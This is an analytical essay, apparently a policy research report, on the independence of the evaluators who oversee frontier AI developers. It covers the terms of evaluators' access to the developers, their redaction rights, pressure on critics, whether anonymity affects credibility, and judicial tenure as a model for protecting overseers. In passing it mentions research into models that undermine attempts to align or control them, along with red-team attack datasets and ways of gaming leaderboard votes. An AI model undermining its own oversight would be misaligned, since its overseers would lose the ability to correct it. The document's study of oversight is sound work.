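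In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. After reading the private version of the risk report, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version implied, and recommended publishing four of the omitted pieces of information.

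A veto can matter even if nobody uses it, because an evaluator may soften a report to avoid one. The harsh tone of the October review makes that less likely here. Anthropic had a more direct role in the wording of other METR publications. When METR tested the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. METR (2026) disclosed this arrangement and said it had approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's document about the model. Readers can't tell from the final text what Anthropic changed, if anything.

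### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab). Transluce published the most specific account of the terms it had accepted.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that begins in early December. Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, and will get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI will pay for the computing power, equipment and workspace but won't pay Transluce or its staff.

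OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It has also promised to publish which access requests OpenAI declined. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete findings.

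The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most important restriction, because METR's Frontier Risk Report focused on what such models could do inside a company. If Transluce found a serious problem in one, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but couldn't publish the result. The committee makes it harder for executives to hide a finding, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it can't give the public an independent view.

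Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team of six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

Critics objected mainly to the gap between these agreements and what OpenAI had promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-level access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the programme falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but welcomes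 the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

The agreements differ in who controls publication and what evaluators can reveal about their limits:

| Work | Developer's control over publication | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No veto, but a company could leave silently | Non-public information about itself | METR chose to flag only highly relevant removals |
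| METR's October review of Anthropic | Veto | Any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR | No veto | Agreed categories, as interpreted by Anthropic | Its level of access and whether it thinks removals were justified |
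| Transluce at OpenAI | No results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Declined access requests and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the project starts and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has used them to exclude a critic. But the rule could also keep an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports off the project. Transluce could reduce that risk by reporting rejected staff, without naming them, as it plans to report rejected requests for access.

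### Insiders who talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on a developer's employees to explain what internal data mean and where problems might be. OpenAI's protocols cover "employee discussions and attestation". An attestation, a formal statement that something is true, can make an interview more reliable because a named person takes responsibility for the answer. But employees may become more cautious if managers can trace a critical statement to the person who made it. Whether attestation helps overall depends on who has to attest, what they attest to, and who can see it. Interviewees face the same trade-off as evaluators but have less protection, because the developer employs them.

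OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It is disputed whether this was retaliation connected with METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denies retaliating against them. The order of events can't establish the motive, because a company might dismiss people for helping an outside investigation or for an unrelated breach of its rules that came to light at the same time.

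If the allegation were true, it would show that an evaluator can be weakened indirectly. METR could keep its access, funding and staff but learn less because employees were afraid to speak. Even a false allegation could have some of this effect if employees believed it.

Anonymity could help the employees an evaluator interviews more than it would help METR itself. The evaluator can interview many people, keep their names from managers and report only what several of them confirm. Confidential interviews give readers less to check, and a developer may still guess the source of a fact that few employees knew. But the evaluator knows who spoke and can question them again, so the information is more accountable than an anonymous tip.

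### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

The writer SE Gyges raised a different concern in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), that METR is too close to Anthropic to be an effective check on it. This kind of capture comes from a shared social circle and can happen without threats or restrictive contracts.

Some of the connections are public. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and became independent in December 2023. In 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of Anthropic's chief executive. The grants came before METR was a separate organisation and don't show that anyone influenced its reports, but a bank examiner with similar connections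 to a bank would expect questions about them.

The wider pool of evaluators is also small. METR has assessed Anthropic repeatedly, now has staff inside OpenAI, and covered both companies, along with Google and Meta, in its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's internal monitoring together. METR's technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood, and Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy. These people have relevant expertise, but a shared blind spot could affect the oversight of several developers at once. Agreement between two evaluators is also less reassuring if they learned to think about the problem in the same place.

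METR's best answer to concerns about its funding is its conflict-of-interest policy. METR says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing those that remain. It also has some room to refuse bad terms because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR uses large quantities of free tokens from developers, but if a company withdrew them, it could presumably buy some of them instead.

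The policy is less useful against social ties and dependence on access. An organisation can prohibit a donation from an Anthropic employee, but it can't sensibly prohibit friendships or require its staff to disagree with Anthropic about AI. However well funded it is, it can't see Anthropic's internal data if Anthropic refuses to provide it. The disclosed job offer also shows that developers remain attractive employers for their evaluators, even when a particular evaluator declines.

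METR's published work offers some evidence against the charge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

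METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, citing its own tests and other evidence that had emerged since the model's release. In October and November, METR again criticised parts of Anthropic's reasoning or disclosures but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An independent evaluator would do this if Anthropic was right for poor reasons, but one that was too friendly might also criticise the details while accepting the conclusion that mattered most to the company. The reviews show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but not what it would do if its evidence pointed to a high risk and a release depended on its answer.

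In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then assess whether an evaluator was competent, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. She considers METR's report on the Hugging Face incident a reasonably good example, although METR didn't publish its prompts or code. She says readers of the report could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

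By this standard, the November assessment of Anthropic was a step backwards, whatever the reason for the redactions. Readers who suspect that METR is too close to Anthropic can't check the redacted evidence, and METR can't cite it in its own defense. Publishing the evidence would address the concern about shared views more directly than changing who signs the report.

Anonymity would make this concern worse. Critics can examine METR's connections because it names its staff and main donors and publishes its conflict-of-interest rules. If the same people wrote unsigned reports, their social ties would still exist but would be harder for outsiders to find.

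### Subpoenas, visa bans and dismissals of officials

Outside critics of technology companies have faced more forceful pressure than the embedded evaluators are known to have faced. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits while it was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their commitments, said OpenAI had demanded records of whom he had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

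OpenAI defended the subpoenas as a legitimate part of the case. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had supported Musk's position in court and that OpenAI wanted to understand who was behind its critics. The subpoenas are documented, but the claim that OpenAI meant to intimidate the recipients is an inference. Intent matters less to a small organisation, which has to find a lawyer either way. Calvin and Johnston don't test models as METR does, but the Midas Project counts as an overseer because it checks and reports on what developers do.

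Governments have also targeted people by name. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pushing American technology platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. Another was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies social media and also tests AI systems. Earlier that year its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and reported that ChatGPT often gave them harmful advice on subjects such as self-harm and drugs.

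Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. He had already faced corporate pressure in 2023, when X, Musk's social network, sued his organisation over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed that case in 2024. The government's 2025 complaint concerned alleged censorship, not the ChatGPT study, but the ban shows that a government can act against the named head of an organisation that evaluates technology companies if it objects to any part of the organisation's work.

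In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates technology companies. The administration said their continued service was inconsistent with its priorities. The dismissals are clear evidence of political removal but weak evidence of pressure over technology, since the commission's work covers much of the economy.

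These cases show that overseers who don't depend on developers' goodwill can still come under pressure. Working entirely from public information avoids the risk of losing access, but an overseer who does so can still receive a subpoena or lose the right to enter a country. None of these people was an embedded evaluator, and their cases don't show that METR or Apollo will face similar treatment.

Anonymity might have protected a junior researcher from a visa ban, because a government has to know whom to exclude. It would have been less practical for Ahmed or Calvin, whose jobs involve speaking publicly and dealing with legislators. It also would not reliably stop a subpoena, because a court can order an organisation to disclose documents that identify its staff. A trusted body that held evaluators' names in confidence could face the same order, so its ability to keep them secret would depend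 on how well the law protected them.

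## Are unnamed AI evaluators believed less?

People probably trust an AI evaluation less when they don't know who did it, but no published study seems to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from experiments on news stories and whistleblowing reports. In most of these, leaving out a name made a claim somewhat less credible, but in some it made little or no difference.

Polls show that the public wants outsiders to check AI systems. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of Americans want independent experts to run safety tests, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Neither result shows whether people also want to know the reviewers' names.

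### Unnamed testers in system cards

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card or model card published with a new model, and some cards mention outside testers without naming them. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, covers Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. The first model card didn't mention external testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them. Google had earlier not answered when Fortune magazine asked directly whether Britain's AI Security Institute was involved. According to the AI Agent Index, Google also mentioned outside red-teamers for its Gemini app without naming them.

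Other developers have named their testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists model documents that credit METR and Apollo Research. A comment about Gemini 3 on the blog thezvi asked why Google hadn't named its testers, since known testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release. Google may have named some elsewhere.

If a card doesn't name the outside testers, the reader knows only that the developer says outside testing took place. The reader can't ask the testers whether the developer summarised their findings fairly, or find out whether they had the right skills or a financial interest in the result. Safety frameworks, which set out a developer's future plans, can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the developer promises testing by internal teams "supplemented by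 external experts", with no detail on the experts' qualifications or methods.

This kind of anonymity does not protect the testers, because the developer hired them and only the public doesn't know who they are. In the earlier worked example, hiding a named overseer's identity only from the public would leave the temptation at 65 but cut the expected blame from 30 towards 0, because the developer has little reason to expose a false all-clear. The testers are therefore as exposed as named overseers, but as weakly accountable as anonymous ones. The problem is less severe in practice because many developers want testers to find faults so that they can fix them.

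### Contractors and crowdworkers

Much red-teaming is done by people the public never hears about. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe growing efforts to move the work from employees to outside vendors, often overseas, which makes it harder to trace. They note that employees who red-team their own company's models may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching non-disclosure agreements. Contractors may well sign similar agreements, but little information about their terms seems to be public.

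Confidentiality can also cover a tester's working notes. According to Charnock and colleagues, agreements with embedded evaluators could restrict offsite copies and set rules for storing, deleting or escrowing notes. They warn that too much developer control could make the assessment less credible. An evaluator who had to hand over or delete their notes would struggle to prove later that a published summary left something out.

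How much readers can check depends on what the developer publishes. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that only three had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. In one of the three, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave, and it released all 38,961 of their attacks. Anyone can try these attacks on another model, regardless of who wrote them.

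However, a list of successful attacks doesn't show what the crowdworkers missed. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. Readers can therefore accept an unnamed red-teamer's warning if it comes with a working attack, but the value of an all-clear depends on the tester's skill, which they can't assess.

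### Anonymous voters on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. Visitors compare answers from two models without seeing their names and choose the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an article on the risks of private AI evaluation, points out that readers don't know the voters' backgrounds or education. A voter who wants to help a particular model can also ask both models to identify themselves before voting.

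In a large crowd, a single careless or dishonest vote matters little, so nobody needs to hold individual voters to account. A crowd offers less protection against an organized campaign. If 1,000 honest votes split evenly between two models and a company's supporters then add 100 votes for one of them, that model has 600 of the 1,100 votes and a lead of about 32 rating points. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* notes that people have boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points. The site's operators might detect such a campaign from unusual voting patterns, but a reader who sees only the final ranking could not.

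### Experiments on unnamed sources

Journalism researchers have studied unnamed sources for decades. Gottfried and Walker (2020) surveyed 10,300 American adults for *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories*. 82% accepted anonymous sources at least sometimes, but 68% said an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible. People don't always know what influences them, though, so experiments are better evidence.

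Experiments on unnamed sources have had mixed results. Pjesivac and Rui (2014) tested 620 people in America and China, and both groups found stories with only anonymous sources less credible than stories with identified ones. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Anonymity and believability* cites a 2009 study that also found a negative effect. But in *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, Smith (2007) found that people rated named and unnamed versions of a whistleblowing story similarly, though stories based on personal allegations were less credible without a name. Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly and how the source was connected to the story's politics. Each change had little or no effect by itself, but together they changed how credible people found the story.

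Reports on frontier models often go to regulators and company boards, so experiments on professional readers may be more relevant. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) gave 83 experienced members of company audit committees an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. Those who received it from an anonymous source found it less credible and devoted fewer resources to investigating it. *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations* found that heads of internal audit departments also considered anonymous reports significantly less credible.

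Hunton and Rose's participants were also more dismissive of allegations that threatened their own reputations. A board that has already approved a model's release would have a similar motive to doubt a warning about it, and could use the evaluator's lack of a name as a respectable excuse.

### A missing name or missing evidence?

Anonymous claims often come with less evidence than signed ones, and readers can't ask the source for more. Readers who distrust them may be reacting to the thin evidence and not to the missing name. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*. They showed investigators simulated exchanges with a whistleblower who was either anonymous or identified. When the whistleblower only sent a report, investigators found the anonymous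 version less credible. When the whistleblower also answered the investigator's messages, there was no statistically significant difference, though a small experiment can miss a real one.

In what appears to be an earlier write-up of the same experiment, 301 participants rated the credibility of reports from 0 to 100. Anonymous reports averaged about 72 and identified ones about 79. The gap was widest when the whistleblower supplied only half of the information and never replied to questions, where the anonymous version scored 65 and the identified one 81. When the whistleblower supplied everything at the start and replied to a follow-up question, the anonymous version scored about 79 and the identified one about 78. Only about 30 people read each version, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a name matters most when a report contains little evidence.

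Documents can also be more persuasive than experts. In the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025), 1,210 Americans read news stories about subjects such as bridge safety and food recalls. They found the stories more credible when they cited public records than when they cited academic experts, social media or no source. The researchers chose nonpolitical subjects, so the result may not hold for a dispute as heated as AI safety.

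If AI evaluation works in the same way, publishing evidence would add more to an unnamed evaluator's credibility than to a famous one's. The crowdworkers' attacks on Anthropic's chatbot came with evidence but no names, and readers lost little by not knowing who the crowdworkers were. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came with a name but only part of the evidence. When a system card cites an unnamed tester and leaves out the test results, readers have neither a name nor evidence to judge by.

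### The dispute over anonymous critics

Anonymous critics also act as overseers when they check AI organisations and publish what they find. An account called Omega criticised AI safety labs in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The series provoked a reply on the same site, *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*.

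The reply mainly objected to hidden motives. Omega had told readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain, but hadn't explained what their interests were. A critic might work for a rival lab or compete for the same grants. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* also appealed to the right to face one's accuser, and objected to unnamed people suggesting that an organisation should stop hiring or receiving funds until it had answered them, because this could be abused. It accepted that anonymity could be useful for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects.

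One answer is that people can check a claim without knowing who made it. If an anonymous critic says that a lab published three papers in a year, anyone can count them, and the lab can correct the number if it is wrong. The count can be accurate even if the critic is a rival. The lab also keeps a basic right of reply, because it can post a response under the critique.

This answer works for facts on the public record but not for everything a critic might say. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accused Omega of mixing facts with subjective judgements and gossip. To weigh a judgement that a lab's research is poor, readers need to know something about the critic's expertise. If the critic reports a private conversation, readers need to know whether the critic was there. A hostile critic can also mislead readers by choosing only unflattering facts, even if each is true. Smith found that personal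 allegations lost credibility without a name but a whistleblowing story didn't, which suggests that readers make a similar distinction.

Asking anonymous critics to disclose their interests isn't enough by itself. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* declares that its author has no ties to Redwood Research, Conjecture or Anthropic, but readers can't check this because the post doesn't name the author. The post's better suggestion is a small panel of trusted people from different organisations, who could examine an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases. Readers would still have to trust the panel, but its members would be named and would be risking their reputations.

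Anonymity helps these critics more than it helps the unnamed testers in system cards. A lab can't threaten the jobs of the people behind Omega, or offer them better ones, if it doesn't know who they are. Critics who depend on the same funders and employers as the labs they criticise might otherwise say nothing.

### When the organisation signs and its staff don't

An organisation that signs a report for its unnamed staff vouches for them much as a newspaper vouches for an unnamed source. But readers may not understand this arrangement. Walsh, in *Trust Tip 6*, recalls a group of video game journalists who assumed that reporters don't know who their anonymous sources are. An evaluation body that withholds its analysts' names should therefore explain that it knows who they are and has checked their work and interests. *Same Scandal, Different Standards*, an experiment with 591 people, found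 that openness from editors could change what readers thought a whistleblower story ought to reveal.

An organisation's name can also reduce trust. Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) describes a test in which 3,432 people rated news articles, some with the outlet's name and some without. Nieman Lab (2018) reports that average trust was about 5% lower when readers saw the name. Readers trusted Vox articles about as much as those from the Associated Press or The New York Times when they didn't know the source, but trusted them less when they did. Someone who considers METR too close to Anthropic might likewise find an unsigned METR report more convincing. That wouldn't be an argument for removing METR's name, because the reader might have good reason to be suspicious.

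A certificate from a recognised body doesn't reliably increase trust either. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research in which seals of approval raised trust in online shops, but one study found that AI certification labels had no effect. People may ignore a label if they don't know what the certifier checked.

An organisation's track record can partly stand in for a person's. The organisation knows who wrote each report and can retrain or dismiss careless staff, and it has reason to because their mistakes damage its reputation. Nobody does this for a pool of unconnected anonymous evaluators.

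But an organisation can have a good average record even if some of its evaluators are bad. Suppose that its ten evaluators, with equal workloads, have caught 80% of the dangers they faced, but eight of them caught 95% and the other two only 20%. Readers who apply the average to every report will trust the two weak evaluators far too much. The record also becomes less informative when experienced people leave or the organisation starts doing a new kind of test.

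Individual staff can have biases that the organisation's name doesn't reveal. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks their models, using its own expert annotators, whom it doesn't name. Readers can find out that OpenAI is a Scale customer, but they can't tell whether the people judging a model also helped write its training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulated this situation with two AI models acting as annotators at rival companies. Each wrote training answers for a new model, then judged both new models. One judge rated the two almost equally, while the other preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time. Human annotators may behave differently, but the simulation shows how a ranking can become biased without anyone cheating.

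The company could help readers guard against this without naming the annotators. It could disclose whether they had also produced training data for the models they were judging, and let an outsider verify the answer. METR did something similar when it disclosed a team member's job offer from Anthropic.

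## Does secure tenure protect judges from pressure, and what does it cost?

Secure tenure protects judges from pressure by whoever would otherwise decide whether they keep their jobs. It doesn't stop other kinds of threat, and it can leave bad judges in office for decades.

Except in the few countries that have concealed judges' names, the parties know who is hearing their case, and the judge usually signs the reasons for the decision. For most judges, exposure (p) in the earlier model is therefore close to 1, and tenure works by reducing B, the value of what an interested party can offer or threaten. But tenure also reduces R, the penalty for a bad decision, because nobody can easily dismiss the judge for it. With the earlier numbers, a fully named overseer facing a penalty of 100 does honest work as long as B is below 25. If tenure cut the penalty to 40, B would have to be below 7, so tenure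 would have to remove almost all of the pressure to make up for the smaller penalty.

### Hamilton's case for permanent office

The US constitution lets federal judges serve during "good behaviour", which in practice means until they die or retire, unless Congress impeaches and removes them. In 1788, while urging Americans to ratify the constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 78* that courts needed this protection because they were the weakest branch of government. They controlled neither the army nor public money, and had "neither force nor will, but merely judgment".

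In Federalist No. 78, Alexander Hamilton opposed reappointing judges periodically, no matter who did it. If the president or Congress reappointed judges, the judges would try to please that branch. If both had a say, judges would be afraid to displease either. If voters decided, judges would court popularity. An AI evaluator whose contract comes up for renewal has the same problem, and giving the decision to a government instead of a developer only changes whom the evaluator has to please.

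Hamilton also thought that temporary posts would deter the best candidates. Few people had both the legal skill and the integrity to be judges, and they wouldn't give up a lucrative practice for a job they might soon lose. He was less troubled by the risk that secure judges would follow their own wishes instead of the law. He replied that this objection, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no separate judges.

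### When an unaccountable official does better

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole compare officials who face re-election, whom they call politicians, with officials who don't, whom they call judges. In their model, an official makes two decisions, one before the election and one after it. Each decision has a popular option, which is probably the right one. The official knows which option is right, but some officials have interests opposed to the public's and prefer the wrong one.

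Suppose that the popular option is right 60% of the time and that 70% of officials share the public's interests. If voters learn nothing about whether the first decision was right before they vote, the model gives these results:

| Who decides | Expected number of right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| The public, by direct vote | 1.20 |
| A judge | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares most about staying in office | 1.30 |
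| A politician who cares most about the decision | 1.44 |

A judge follows their own preference, which is right 70% of the time. A politician desperate to stay in office first picks the popular option, regardless of which option is right, and follows their own preference only after winning re-election. Voters can't tell from that first choice whether such a politician shares their interests, because those who do and those who don't choose the same way. A politician who cares more about the decision makes the same first choice as a judge. Voters can then replace those who chose the unpopular option, since only about 61% of them share the public's interests, compared with 70% of potential replacements.

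Secure tenure therefore works better when officials badly want to keep their posts and usually know better than the public. If the popular option were right 80% of the time, a direct vote would do better than both the judge and a politician who badly wants to stay in office.

In one extension of Maskin and Tirole's model, officials must make an effort to find out which option is right. Politicians are less likely than judges to do so, because they could lose their jobs by acting on the answer, and Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges should take highly technical decisions. In another extension, even a politician desperate to stay in office will choose correctly if voters are very likely to discover before the election whether the first decision was right. AI evaluation is highly technical, and a missed danger may not surface for years, so both results favour secure overseers.

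However, tenure can't make up for a bad choice of overseer. Suppose a developer picked the overseers, only half of them shared the public's interests, and the popular option was right 60% of the time. A secure overseer would get 1.0 decisions right on average, compared with 1.1 for one who had to please the public to stay. Maskin and Tirole also argue that unaccountable officials should have less discretion, because the public can't remove the bad ones based on their decisions. Courts fit this pattern because they rule only on the cases people bring to them and have to apply existing law.

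### What judges do before elections

Trial judges in Pennsylvania face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found that even this seemingly mild pressure changed their sentences. They examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Judges in the same district faced voters in different years, which helps separate the effect of elections from general trends in sentencing.

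In similar cases, judges about to face the voters imposed sentences about three months longer than judges who had just won a vote, and the median sentence was about a year. Huber and Gordon attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment in their sample to approaching elections.

Their explanation is that voters know almost nothing about most cases but do hear when an offender who got a short sentence commits another crime. An excessive sentence rarely makes the news. Judges therefore protect themselves by being harsh, even if most voters would prefer a fair sentence. An AI evaluator who depends on a developer for renewal would probably be too lenient instead. The developer will certainly notice a false alarm that delays a release, but it may never learn of a danger the evaluator missed, or may not mind.

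Using data from the same state, Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, found evidence that judges with a reputation for leniency become stricter as elections approach, while those with a reputation for strictness become more lenient. Huber and Gordon had looked for such a pattern but estimated that even the strictest judges became harsher. The two studies differ on how strict judges respond, but both suggest that elections affect sentences.

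Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied felony sentences in Washington State between 1995 and 2006, including 18,447 for assault, murder, rape and robbery. Judges there stand for election every four years and may face a challenger. Their sentences for these serious crimes were around 10% longer at the end of the electoral cycle than at the beginning, and exceeded the recommended range 50% more often. There was no such cycle for less serious crimes, which voters are less likely to hear about, and sentences in neighbouring Oregon didn't follow Washington's pattern. Judges who were about to retire showed no cycle either, which suggests that the prospect of re-election caused the longer sentences.

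A threat to one judge can also influence others. Gordon (2024), reviewing research on judicial elections, describes a study in which other judges' average sentences rose by around 30% after campaigners announced an attempt to recall a Californian judge over a sentence many people thought too lenient. AI evaluators who saw a developer cut off another evaluator might likewise become more cautious, even if nobody had threatened them.

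These studies don't show that the longer sentences were wrong. Gordon points out that there is no neutral standard for the correct sentence, and judges may be too lenient when they feel safe. But a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on when the judge next faces the voters. Gordon also cites a study of Kansas in which the extra punishment before elections fell entirely on black defendants, which is much harder to defend.

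### When politicians decide who stays

Judges still face pressure when politicians, rather than voters, decide whether they keep their jobs. The economist Joanna Shepherd compared the votes of state supreme court judges with the party of whoever would make that decision. According to *Professionals or Politicians* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2007), she found that judges of either party were more likely to favour traditional Republican interests when Republicans would decide, and traditional Democratic interests when Democrats would. The effect was smaller for judges who faced reappointment than for those who faced an election.

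Gordon describes a death penalty study with similar results. State supreme court judges were more likely to uphold death sentences where public opinion favoured them, both in states with partisan elections and in states where the governor or legislature reappoints judges. The study found no such relationship in states with nonpartisan elections, or in states where a commission nominates judges who later face a yes-or-no vote. But judges in those states upheld more death sentences overall, so the judges who were less responsive to public opinion were not more lenient.

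Both studies compare states that differ in many ways besides how they choose judges. The Washington study is stronger evidence because it follows judges in one state through the electoral cycle.

### The case for elected judges

People want more from a judge than independence from pressure. Choi and colleagues also measured how many opinions judges wrote and how often courts in other states cited them, a rough sign of quality. They studied all 408 judges who served on the states' highest courts between 1998 and 2000. Opinions by appointed judges attracted more citations, but elected judges wrote many more opinions, enough to outweigh the small difference in quality.

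Choi and colleagues also found that elected judges were no less independent. They counted a judge as independent if the judge often wrote against colleagues from the same party. This is a weak measure, as they acknowledge, because a judge might do so out of personal dislike or because the colleagues weren't partisan enough. It also can't detect a judge who imposes a longer sentence to avoid a hostile advertisement.

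The comparison provides even less evidence about secure tenure, because only three of the 12 states in the appointed group gave judges life or near-life terms. Most of the others had terms of six to 14 years, after which judges could seek reappointment. The study therefore mostly compares judges who need to please voters with judges who need to please politicians.

Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum were less favourable to elections in *To Elect or to Appoint*. They studied criminal decisions in state supreme courts and estimated that judges shielded from voters had better information, were more willing to change their initial view and made fewer mistakes. But they could not observe mistakes directly, so they inferred the error rates from a statistical model of how judges vote, and their result depends on that model.

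How a state first selects its judges also affects their work, whatever their tenure. Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, studied reforms between 1947 and 1994 that replaced partisan elections with nonpartisan ones or with expert commissions. They compared judges who sat on the same court in the same year, and so faced the same rules for staying, but had been selected under different systems. Judges selected by nonpartisan elections or commissions wrote opinions that later judges cited with approval more often.

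### Life terms, renewable terms and single long terms

Judges with life tenure don't need to please anyone to be reappointed, but they may stay after their work has declined. In *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of U.S. State Supreme Courts* (2022), Ash and MacLeod compared changes in courts whose states introduced a retirement age, usually between 70 and 75, with changes in courts whose states did not. The reform lowered the age of working judges by two to four years and raised positive citations to a court's opinions by about 25–30%.

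The gain in citations was larger than the change in age alone would predict. Some of the best older judges came back part-time, and younger judges produced more after the reform, which suggests that the oldest judges had been slowing the whole court. Citations measure influence, not correctness, but a gain this large is hard to dismiss. According to Ballotpedia, 31 states and the District of Columbia now have a mandatory retirement age for judges.

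A single long, nonrenewable term would keep most of the protection and limit this drawback. In 2003 a commission of the American Bar Association recommended that state judges serve one term of 15 years or until a retirement age. The European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms in 2010. The retiring judges in Washington are indirect evidence for this design, since they were not seeking another term and their decisions did not follow the electoral cycle.

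| Arrangement | Pressure over the job | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Life term | Very little once in office | Weak or declining judges can stay for decades |
| Renewable term | From whoever decides on renewal | Decisions may change as renewal approaches |
| Single long term | From possible future employers, towards the end | Good judges have to leave, and nobody can reward them with another term |

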